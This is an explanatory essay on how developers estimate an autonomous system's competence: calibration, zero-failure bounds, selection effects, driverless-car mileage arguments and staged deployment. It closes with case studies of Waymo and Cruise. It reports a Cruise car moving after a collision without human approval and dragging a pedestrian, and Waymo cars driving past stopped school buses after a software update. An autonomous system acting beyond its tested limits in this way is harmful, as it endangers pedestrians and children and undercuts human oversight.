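# Matching an autonomous system's estimate of its own competence to its true competence

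## Competence, autonomy and what a short test can show

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions with little human direction, such as a driverless car, a delivery robot or a software agent that edits code. Its developers decide, largely from tests, how much it may do before a person must approve, watch or take over. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) describes how that can go wrong, using the example of a self-driving car that may at first drive unsupervised only on highways, by day and in clear weather. Developers who set such limits intend to keep the car working below its true competence, but early tests can lead them to overestimate that competence. Caution then protects them less than they think, because they measure their safety margin from the estimate. Suppose they believe that a robot completes 98% of its deliveries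 and, to be safe, give it duties fit for a robot that completes 90%. If the true figure is 85%, they have still given it duties beyond its competence.

The problem involves three quantities. True competence is how well the system would perform over all the situations it will meet in use, and nobody observes it directly. The developers' estimate is what they infer about it from tests, simulations and experience with earlier versions. Self-assessed competence is the system's own estimate of how well it will perform, either in general or on one task. (Basich and colleagues use the word competence more narrowly, for the level of autonomy that works out best in a given situation.)

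A robot's estimate of its competence can be wrong when its developers' estimate is right, and vice versa. Basich and colleagues mention the case of a robot whose sensors fail to detect black ice on a pavement. The robot will rate its chances as highly as on a dry day, although its developers know they are lower. Conversely, a robot that has failed at the same kerb all week has evidence its developers lack if they last tested it in the spring.

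### Levels of autonomy

A level of autonomy is a set of limits on what a system may do without human approval, supervision or control. Basich and colleagues give four levels for a car. For example, a car may have to enter the oncoming lane to pass a truck parked on a narrow road. With no autonomy, the human driver steers around the truck. With verified autonomy, the car proposes the manoeuvre and waits for the driver's explicit approval. With supervised autonomy, the car goes ahead while the driver watches, ready to take the wheel. With unsupervised autonomy, the car passes the truck whether or not anyone is watching.

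A car may be allowed to drive unsupervised on a dry highway but still need approval to pass a truck. An autonomy profile lists the levels of autonomy the car may use for each action in each situation. Basich and colleagues built a planner that learns to adjust such a profile from its supervisor's reactions.

An overall success rate is enough for developers to choose a level of autonomy for a whole class of situations, but a system that may call for help needs an estimate of how likely it is to succeed at the current task.

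### Calibration and discrimination

Estimates for single tasks can be good in one respect and useless in another. Suppose two forecasters predict a robot's chance of success on each of ten tasks, and the robot then completes seven and fails at three. The flat forecaster gives every task 70%. The ranking forecaster gives 90% to each of the seven tasks the robot completes and 80% to each of the three it fails.

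The flat forecaster is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. It gave all ten tasks a 70% chance of success, and seven succeeded. But its forecasts don't help decide which tasks to hand to a person. That takes discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks that will succeed than to those that will fail. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher forecast, with ties counting half. The flat forecaster ties on all 21 pairs and scores 0.5, the same as chance. The ranking forecaster orders all 21 correctly and scores 1, the maximum.

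The ranking forecaster is still badly overconfident. It predicts a mean success rate of 87%, but the robot achieved 70%, a difference of 17 percentage points.

Two further measures quantify such errors. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups forecasts into bins and averages the gap between the mean forecast and the actual success rate in each bin, weighting each bin by its share of the tasks. The ranking forecaster has seven tasks at 90% with a success rate of 100%, and three at 80% with a success rate of zero, so its ECE is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.31. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with success counting as 1 and failure as 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

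| | Flat forecaster | Ranking forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 70% for all ten | 90% for the seven successes, 80% for the three failures |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 17 points |
| ECE | 0 | 0.31 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.199 |

ECE and the Brier score rank the two forecasters in opposite order because the Brier score measures both discrimination and calibration, while ECE measures only calibration. ECE also depends on the bins. Putting all ten of the ranking forecaster's predictions into one bin from 80% to 90% lowers its ECE from 0.31 to 0.17 for the same forecasts.

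The ranking forecaster is more useful for deciding when the robot should call for help. A rule to call whenever the forecast falls below 85% would catch all three failures, whereas any threshold on the flat forecaster's predictions sends either every task to a person or none. Ten tasks are far too few to measure calibration in practice. Even if every task truly had a 70% chance of success, exactly seven of ten would succeed only about 27% of the time.

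### Twenty successes in twenty trials

Suppose a delivery robot completes all 20 of its test deliveries. Its observed success rate is 100%, and the textbook 95% error bar wrongly suggests there is no uncertainty about that figure. The error bar is the observed rate p plus or minus 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of trials, so its width is zero when p is 1. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found zero-width error bars on a 20-question test of language models' use of tools. The formula can also be unreliable when scores are imperfect. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

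A better way is to ask how unreliable the robot could be and still pass. If it fails each delivery independently with probability f, it completes 20 without a failure with probability (1 − f)^20. Setting this equal to 5% gives f = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, since a robot that fails more often would have less than a 5% chance of a clean run. A robot that fails on 10% of deliveries would still have a clean run of 20 about 12% of the time, and one that fails on 5% would have one about 36% of the time. A single failure among the 20 would have raised the bound to about 22%.

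The Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, a distribution for how plausible each success rate was before the test. With a uniform prior, all rates from 0 to 100% are equally plausible, and the distribution after the test is Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures). For 20 successful deliveries and no failures, this is Beta(21, 1), which has a mean of 21/22, or about 95%. The probability that the true success rate is above 95% is about two thirds, but the probability that it is above 99% is only 19%. The chance that the next 20 deliveries also all succeed is 21/41, or about 51%.

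*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that the choice of prior matters a great deal when a test records no failures. Before any trials, the uniform prior gives even odds that the failure rate exceeds 50%, which is implausible for a robot that has reached a formal test. After 20 trials without a failure, the mean failure rate is 4.5% under the uniform prior but 2.4% under Beta(0.5, 0.5), another common prior that statisticians regard as uninformative. Winkler and colleagues recommend basing the prior on whatever real knowledge is available. In their medical example, 167 patients received a new contrast agent and none had a serious reaction. The data alone give an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk, but a prior based on the older agent's known risk of 0.15% lowers the bound to 0.11%. A robot's prior could likewise be based on the record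 of an earlier version, but only to the extent that the new version behaves like the old one, which is often what the test was supposed to find out.

After n trials without failure, the upper bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small f, the logarithm of 1 − f is close to −f. For 20 trials this gives 15%, which is slightly too high. For 100 trials it gives 3%, for 300 it gives 1%, and for 3,000 it gives 0.1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 operations without a complication. Estimates of how far a driverless car must travel to show that it is safe are based on the same reasoning, with miles in place of trials.

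### Picking the best result

These results assume one system and one test. Developers usually try several versions and keep the one that does best, and this alone inflates the score. Suppose ten versions each have a true success rate of 80% and each attempts 20 tasks, with all results independent. The best of the ten scores about 93% on average. There is a 90% chance that it scores at least 90%, and an 11% chance that at least one version completes all 20 tasks, which a single version would do about once in 86 tests. Because the versions are equally good, the developers have only picked the luckiest one, and they should expect it to score 80% on 20 new tasks. With 100 tasks per version instead of 20, the best score would average about 86%.

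Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated that it inflated the top scores on 14 public benchmarks for language models by between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks and 173 entries, two entries tied for the lead at 79.2%, and the correction lowered that score by 0.9 points. This is much less than in the ten-version example, mainly because luck affects a score less over 500 tasks than over 20. It still matters for claims of progress, because seven of the 13 increases in that benchmark's top score in 2025 were smaller than the estimated inflation.

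Selection does the most harm when outsiders cannot see it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models by users' votes, where some companies tested many private variants and published only the best. In the paper's simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points on the Arena's scale. Readers who see only the published variant cannot correct for this, because the correction depends on how many variants were tested.

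### What more trials of the same kind cannot cure

More tasks, or a fresh test of the winner, will shrink the errors described so far, but not the error caused by distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which developers tested a system and those in which people use it. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives an example with two tasks. An agent succeeds at the hard task 20% of the time and at the easy one 80% of the time. If the hard task comes up three times in four, the overall success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 35%. If the easy task comes up three times in four, the rate is 65%. Developers who test the agent on the easy mix and release it into the hard one will overestimate its success rate by 30 percentage points, and a thousand more tests on the easy mix will only make them more confident in the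 65% estimate.

Developers try to keep the situations a system meets in use similar to those in its tests by limiting its operating domain, meaning the roads, weather, hours or tasks for which they approve it. This works only to the extent that they know which features of a situation matter. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a study of military testing from the Institute for Defense Analyses, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) argue that testers can reason from tested to untested conditions only if they understand how the system reaches its decisions. Otherwise, testers have little evidence beyond the cases they tried.

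The 3/n rule requires independent trials, and twenty deliveries along four routes, five on each, may be too alike to count as twenty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that when a language-model test asks several questions about one passage of text, and the answers always succeed or fail together, each group of questions counts as a single observation. If deliveries along the same route behaved this way, the robot's 20 successes would count as only four, and the upper bound on its failure rate would be 1 − 0.05^(1/4), about 53% instead of 14%. Real cases lie between these extremes. Bowyer and colleagues add that the usual correction for grouped questions also fails to give reliable intervals when the test is small.

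Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of error in a formula. If a test tries each of M tasks N times, the variance of the average score is (τ² + v/N)/M, where τ² is the variance of the true success rate from task to task and v is the average variance of a single attempt at a fixed task. Extra attempts at the same tasks shrink only v/N. Suppose the robot always succeeds on half of all routes and succeeds 60% of the time on the other half, so that its true rate is 80%. Then τ² is 0.04 and v is 0.12. One attempt on each of 20 routes gives a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and five attempts on each of four routes give about 13. Even unlimited attempts on four routes would leave a standard deviation of 10 points, so they would estimate the robot's overall success rate less precisely than one attempt on each of 20 routes.

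New tasks can also be too alike. A software agent's score depends on both its language model and its scaffold, the program that gives the model tools and turns its output into actions. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the variation in benchmark scores reflects lasting differences between models. Given the limited range of scaffolds in their data, adding even infinitely many similar tasks would raise that figure by at most about 0.10. They also point out that good results on new tasks similar to the benchmark's do not establish that the benchmark represents real use.

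### The cost of an estimate that is too low

Assuming the worst about a robot's competence can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose that a failed delivery loses somebody ten minutes, and that a call for help takes one minute and always prevents the failure. Calling is then worthwhile only when the chance of failure exceeds 10%. A robot that truly fails 5% of the time should work alone, which loses an average of half a minute per delivery. Developers who have seen 20 clean trials and use the upper bound of 14% will expect to lose 1.4 minutes per delivery if the robot works alone, so they will have it call every time, which takes twice as much time as leaving it alone. The posterior mean of 4.5% would have led them to the right choice. Winkler and colleagues warn against using an upper bound as if it were the best estimate. In their example, a cautiously high figure for a medical test's false-positive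 rate led to an underestimate of the chance that a newborn with a positive result had the disorder, 1.8% instead of the 5.3% given by their full calculation.

The evidence needed before a robot works alone depends on how much time a failure wastes. If a failure wastes a thousand minutes, the robot should work alone only when its failure rate is below 0.1%, and by the 3/n rule, showing that takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) similarly advises constraining a system loosely at first where failures are minor and tightly where they are serious.

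Needless calls have other drawbacks. Basich and colleagues list the time a car spends waiting for a remote operator, the work its supervisor could be doing instead, and the fatigue of someone who has to take control repeatedly. A system that starts with too little autonomy can also get stuck there. If it never works unsupervised, it produces no record of how well it does so, and its developers have no grounds for raising the limit. Basich and colleagues note that some very restrictive starting profiles permanently prevent a system from reaching its best way of working.

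Porter and colleagues propose a way to start a system with little autonomy and still collect the evidence needed to give it more, modelled on the training of hospital doctors. Developers train the system in all its skills but at first let it use only the least risky one, under supervision. While it works, it records what it would have done with the riskier skills, and developers give it more autonomy as these records accumulate. Because the records come from real use, they also help against distribution shift. They are limited, though, because a log of what a robot would have done at a junction does not show how the other traffic would have responded.

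## How many failure-free miles show that a driverless car is safe

In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. In a 2016 RAND Corporation report, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they do no worse. Their simplest calculation is the 3/n rule with miles in place of trials. Showing with 95% confidence that the death rate is no higher than r per mile requires n = −ln(0.05)/r miles without a death, or about 275 million miles if r is the human rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by the end of 2015.

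A fleet safer than human drivers can easily fail a test that requires 275 million miles without a death. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would cause three deaths on average over that distance, so it would pass only 5% of the time. A fleet with half the human death rate would pass 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the human rate would pass 74% of the time.

Kalra and Paddock treat 275 million miles as a lower limit because real fleets will have fatal crashes. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, researchers need to observe about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If a fleet's death rate is 20% below the human rate, a test of about 5 billion miles has only an even chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80% takes 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the fleet is only 5% safer.

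| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence, | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| that the rate is no higher than the human one, if there are no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| that a fleet 20% better than human drivers is better (80% chance of detection) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

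### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft long before driverless cars. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a flight-control system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so engineers testing a single copy would wait an average of more than a million years for one failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

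One possible way around this is to extrapolate. Each time the software fails in testing, programmers fix the fault, and a reliability growth model predicts future failures from the improving record. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after one fix to 0.08% after six. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but the last of those faults alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

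Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early. The remaining faults are harder to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less. In the tests of one command and control system, the mean time to failure rose by a factor of 3.6 between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time rose by a factor of nearly 12. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

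Cars have a less demanding target than airliners. At 25 miles an hour, the death rate with human drivers is about 0.27 per million hours, some 270 times the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours that Littlewood and Strigini quote for civil aircraft. A large fleet could therefore test this target directly, but only once it is on the road.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The main reply to these calculations is that developers usually know something about a system before they test it. For example, a driverless car may have a simple backup system that brings it to a safe stop, and engineers can verify that system by conventional methods. Bayesian inference can use this knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which few people could defend in detail.

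*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which doesn't require the assessor to specify a full prior. She states only a belief that she can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below this limit". The method then uses whichever of the infinitely many priors consistent with that belief leads to the least favourable conclusion.

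As an illustration, suppose that engineers are 90% sure that a system never fails, but have no idea how often it fails if they are wrong. The system then completes 1,000 trials without a failure. If the remaining 10% of the prior sits on a single failure rate q, Bayes' theorem gives the chance of failure on the next trial as

0.1 × q(1 − q)^1000 / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)^1000).

The chance of failure on the next trial is highest, at about 4 in 100,000, when q is about 1 in 960. With a much larger q, the system would almost certainly have failed already, and a much smaller one makes failure on the next trial unlikely. Spreading the 10% over several failure rates cannot raise the chance above this maximum. A uniform prior would give 1/1,002, or about 100 in 100,000.

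The 25-fold improvement comes almost entirely from the 90%. In the worst case, the trials raise the probability that the system never fails only from 90% to 96%. With weaker prior beliefs, the same 1,000 trials give much worse figures:

| Prior belief that the system never fails | Chance of failure on the next trial, at most | Chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000, at most |
|---|---|---|
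| 99% | 0.4 in 100,000 | 0.25% |
| 90% | 4 in 100,000 | 2.6% |
| 50% | 28 in 100,000 | 17% |
| 10% | 110 in 100,000 | 52% |
| Uniform prior, for comparison | 100 in 100,000 | 50% |

An assessor who starts at 10% therefore ends up slightly worse off than with a uniform prior, and one with no belief to state gets no useful limit.

Zhao and colleagues also apply the method to RAND's question. Their assessor believes with probability θ that the cars are at least 100 times safer than human drivers. The worst prior puts the remaining probability on cars only slightly more dangerous than human drivers, because those are the unsafe cars most likely to pass the test. For 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, the fleet must drive ln(19(1 − θ)/θ)/(p − ε) miles without a death, where p is the human death rate and ε is a hundredth of it. The required distance is 476 million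 miles when θ is 10%, about the same as RAND's 275 million when θ is about 50%, 69 million when θ is 90%, and zero when θ is 95%.

A single death reverses the advantage of a strong belief. By the same method, the assessor who was 90% sure would now need about 1.6 billion miles in total, compared with 435 million under the classical calculation. This is because her stated belief allows for cars so safe that they almost never kill anyone. If the good cars are that safe, even one death is strong evidence that the cars being tested are not among them.

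So the argument depends on whether anyone can justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest finding out what share of earlier systems that passed similar checks proved free of dangerous faults after long use. For a new kind of car, there may be few such systems, and they may not be very similar to it. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where safety assessments made in advance were badly wrong.

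Even a small chance of such an error can account for most of the risk. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) supposed that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident on at most one flight in 10 million, while the other 10% average one every 100 flights. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the bad 10%. Safe operation quickly reduces this risk, because a model that bad would soon have an accident. With these figures, 500 flights without an accident would bring the risk on the next flight below 1 in 100,000.

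### Extending service in stages

Regulators face a similar difficulty with a new aircraft. As *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out, the Airbus A320 series had made over 62 million flights, while testing before certification might include only a thousand. Tests on that scale cannot justify confidence that the aircraft will be safe throughout its working life. However, regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months of service, when few of the aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record can justify another six months with a larger fleet. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, turn this idea into a method for introducing a new type of system while keeping the risk of accidents acceptable.

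In the earlier illustration, engineers began 90% sure that the system never fails. After 1,000 failure-free trials, they can put the chance of any failure in the next 1,000 at no more than 2.6%. If those also succeed, the same limit applies to the next 2,000, and then to the next 4,000, because it depends only on the ratio of planned trials to past trials. Extending operation by a tenth at each stage would lower the limit to about 0.4% per stage. Going straight from 1,000 trials to a million would raise it to 9.9%.

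The risks of successive stages add up, though under this prior their total cannot exceed 10%, the probability that the system is faulty at all. If it is faulty, working in stages can prevent a long series of failures before anyone reacts, but not the first failure. A system that fails once in 1,000 trials would fail about 1,000 times in a million trials if nobody stopped it, but only about once in a stage of 1,000. This protection requires developers to notice failures promptly and halt the expansion when one occurs.

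Passengers, pedestrians and other drivers bear the risk in the meantime. The 2.6% figure also assumes the same 90% belief as before. If that belief is only 50%, the risk during each doubling is up to 17%, which few people would accept if failure meant a death.

### Software updates and different roads

All these calculations assume that the failure rate stays the same, but developers change their cars' software while they collect miles. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests support a claim about a car's reliability only if they were run on the same software version, and each new version needs some road testing. One argument for a strict rule, from Littlewood and Strigini, is that a fix can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be than the old one. But Waymo, an American driverless taxi company, was covering over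 4 million miles a week in 2026, and even at that pace a fleet would have to run one unchanged version for more than a year to reach 275 million miles.

Zhao and colleagues look for a middle ground between discarding the old miles and counting them in full. Suppose an earlier version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the assessor who began 90% sure. The new version needs no further miles if she is certain that it is no more dangerous than the old one, about 19 million if she is 99% sure, and about 170 million if she is 80% sure. The last figure is more than the 69 million miles the old version needed.

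This happens even though she has more evidence than before, because she holds a strong belief about the old version directly, but about the new one only by comparison with the old. If she could defend the same 90% belief about the new version on its own merits, she would need only 69 million miles. After a company updates its cars, the value of its record therefore depends heavily on how well it can show that the update did no harm. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a constant failure rate may still be a reasonable first approximation if a simple safety system without machine learning catches most of the dangerous failures of the changing software.

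Failure-free driving on one set of roads may add only limited confidence that a car is safe on another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which a car moves to an operating domain with fewer difficult situations. An assessor who has seen 200 failure-free driving scenarios in the new domain can be 84.4% confident that the car fails in fewer than one scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old domain raises her confidence only to 89.9%. More of them would add little, because her beliefs about the car and about how the two domains compare limit how much the old evidence can raise her confidence.

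Even ordinary city driving is much more dangerous in some cities than in others. Waymo's figures, compiled from police reports, put human drivers' rate of crashes causing serious injury or death at 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco but 0.10 in Phoenix. Waymo therefore weights its human benchmark by where its cars drive within each city, but it lacks the data to adjust for the time of day. The comparison also excludes freeways, and the cities in it get little snow. Analysts have also noted that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The record therefore gives little direct evidence about safety on icy rural roads.

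### What the largest fleets can now establish

Less severe crashes provide evidence much sooner than deaths. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply to the RAND report on a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) argued that crashes might be the more practical measure. Seat belts and airbags will still keep many crashes from being fatal in driverless cars. From RAND's graph, he estimated that 100 cars each driving 10,000 miles in a year could be enough to show that their crash rate was no worse than that of human drivers.

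Waymo's published record is now far beyond that. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas, and the company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places:

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
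| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The injury rate comes from about 180 crashes, well over the 96 events that RAND's formula requires for a precision of 20%. The rate for serious injury or death comes from only about three crashes, but its 95% upper limit is about 0.03 per million miles, roughly a seventh of the human benchmark. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain either difference. Errors in the comparison are harder to rule out. Human drivers do not report every crash, and Waymo corrects its benchmark for underreporting only in the any-injury category. For its own cars, Waymo counts a crash as causing serious injury or death only if a police report confirms it, and some reports may not arrive before publication.

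The total also combines miles from many software releases. Waymo explains that splitting the record by release would weaken the statistics, and that recent miles make up a growing share of the total. The combined record is good evidence of how the service has performed, but weaker evidence about the current release.

Fewer injuries do not necessarily mean fewer deaths. Bishop's suggestion works best if a given crash is about as likely to kill someone whether or not a human was driving, but the mix of crashes is clearly different. Compared with the human benchmark, Waymo's cars have 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. If intersection crashes are deadlier than rear-end crashes, deaths should fall by more than injuries. But a rare fault that led mostly to fatal crashes would hardly show in the injury figures.

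Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, and it does not report them separately. Its total mileage is very close to RAND's requirement of 275 million, but that figure applies only if there have been no deaths. The requirement rises to 435 million miles with one death and 578 million with two. RAND's national death rate also includes freeways and rural roads, so it is only a rough standard for city taxis.

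RAND's figure of 11 billion miles is for a fleet only 20% safer than human drivers, and driving that far would take more than 50 years at 4 million miles a week. A fleet with a death rate 80% below human drivers' would have an 87% chance of driving 578 million miles with no more than two deaths, which would be enough to show that it was safer. At its 2026 pace, Waymo would reach that distance around the end of 2027.

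## Driverless taxis: from test record to wider service

Waymo began carrying passengers without a driver long before its cars had driven hundreds of millions of miles. When Waymo (2020) described how it approves such service, its cars had covered more than 20 million miles in self-driving mode, but only 74,000 without a person ready to take over. Even with no injuries in those 74,000 miles, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on the injury-crash rate at about 40 per million miles, roughly ten times the human benchmark. Waymo therefore had to rely on other evidence.

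### How Waymo decides that a car is ready

In a new area, Waymo's staff first drive the cars themselves. Next, the software drives while a trained operator sits ready to take control. Driverless service comes last, starting in a small area with few trips and growing only while the cars perform as expected. Each step needs its own approval, as does every new software version, major hardware change and significant enlargement of the operating domain. A car that Waymo has approved for residential streets with a 25 mph limit may need a separate analysis before it drives on roads with a mix of speed limits.

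Before removing the operator, Waymo estimates how the current software would perform if it were already driving alone in that area. One method is to rerun recorded drives with that software in control, which Waymo can do on a very large scale. The other uses real drives with an operator on board. Whenever the operator takes control, engineers simulate what would have happened otherwise. If an operator brakes for a cyclist, for example, the engineers record a collision only if the simulated car hits the cyclist, and they then estimate how severe it would have been.

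The result is an expected collision rate at each level of severity, which Waymo compares with a benchmark for human drivers in similar conditions. Waymo also measures how often the cars complete their trips and whether they obey traffic rules, including rules that rarely apply. The hardware has to pass separate tests, such as how well the brakes and steering work when a part fails. Waymo sets targets for each of these areas before a launch, but the final decision rests on engineering judgement rather than a formula.

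The simulations depend on assumptions about how other people would have reacted to the car, and Waymo acknowledges that this adds uncertainty. Tests on a closed course can measure how hard the real car brakes, but not how a startled cyclist would swerve. Recorded drives also contain only situations that earlier cars happened to encounter.

According to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), Waymo treats its acceptance criteria in its later procedure as predictions until deployment, when early service tests whether approval was right. Waymo monitors the cars after each release, and engineers on call day and night can take all or part of the fleet off the road. This resembles the staged extension of service that Bishop and colleagues recommend, and both depend on someone noticing the first failure.

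### Cruise: the car's error

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, started driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and began charging for them in June 2022. Its cars got in the way of emergency crews, which caused friction with the city. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reports that a Cruise car collided with a fire truck a week after the company's latest approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission. The crash injured a passenger, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to scale back.

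On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan struck a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel into Cruise's dealings with regulators and one by the engineering firm Exponent into the technical causes.

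Exponent traced the dragging to the software's wrong conclusion about where the car had been hit. After a collision, Cruise's software chose between an emergency stop and pulling over, based partly on which side of the car had been hit. It determined the side from the last detected positions of nearby objects. The woman was so close to the front of the car that its lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, could detect only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore registered a side impact and chose to pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not treat the spot as a valid stopping place.

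A camera on the left side showed the woman's legs throughout. The software detected them briefly but never classified them as part of a person. The car made its final stop only after its wheels had turned by different amounts, which the software treated as a malfunction. Without that stop, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the dragging.

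Koopman and Exponent differ more over the first impact. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it, since the woman landed in the lane only 0.78 seconds before the car reached her. Koopman points out that braking immediately would have prevented contact, whereas the car took about half a second to respond. Earlier, while she was crossing its lane, the car had also more than doubled its speed because it predicted that she would be out of the way in time. It then tracked her as she stood in front of the approaching Nissan, but did not plan for a possible collision between the two. Koopman and Exponent have no such disagreement about the second movement. Exponent also says that an attentive driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

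### Cruise: the company's errors

The car misjudged its situation, but Cruise had decided to let the software act on such judgements and move the car after a collision without anyone's approval. In the terms used earlier, this was unsupervised autonomy. Remote staff in Arizona connected within about five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. With verified autonomy, it would have stayed where it was until one of them had looked at the video. Koopman argues that the car should have needed approval to move, because it had recently tracked a pedestrian, who had probably been struck, and had then lost sight of her.

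Cruise described the crash as its first pedestrian injury in over five million miles of driving. By the 3/n rule, five million miles without such an injury would put the rate below about 0.6 per million miles. That is useful evidence about how often the cars injured pedestrians, but not about how a car would behave with an injured person underneath it, because the record contained no such case.

Cruise then gave outsiders an incomplete account. Shortly after midnight, its press staff drafted a statement that the car had stopped completely right after the impact, not yet knowing that this was wrong. By morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Executives still did not mention the dragging when they briefed officials, but played them a video, often over a poor connection. They also did not correct what they had told the press. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on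 24 October, partly because the company had failed to disclose the dragging. The chief executive resigned. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), the company dismissed nine executives, laid off 24% of its staff and cancelled its plans to expand.

The firmest conclusion is that Cruise let its cars pull over unaided, a freedom that its driving record could not have tested. One crash of this kind does not show that Cruise's cars were more dangerous overall than human drivers, and the investigations do not establish that managers relied on five million good miles when they allowed this. Quinn Emanuel, whose clients included both Cruise and General Motors (Smith, 2024), did not review Cruise's safety processes.

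### Waymo and the school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children, and stay stopped while its signals are on. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

Waymo gave its explanation to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a feature that kept cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and moved the car on to clear the path. Waymo says this behaviour appeared only with that release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September.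 Littlewood and Strigini warned about this risk of software changes.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. On the same day in Atlanta, a car stopped beside a school bus, then drove around its front and past its stop sign, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta case from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA noted that the fleet had passed 100 million miles and was adding about two million a week, and judged that similar incidents had very likely happened before.

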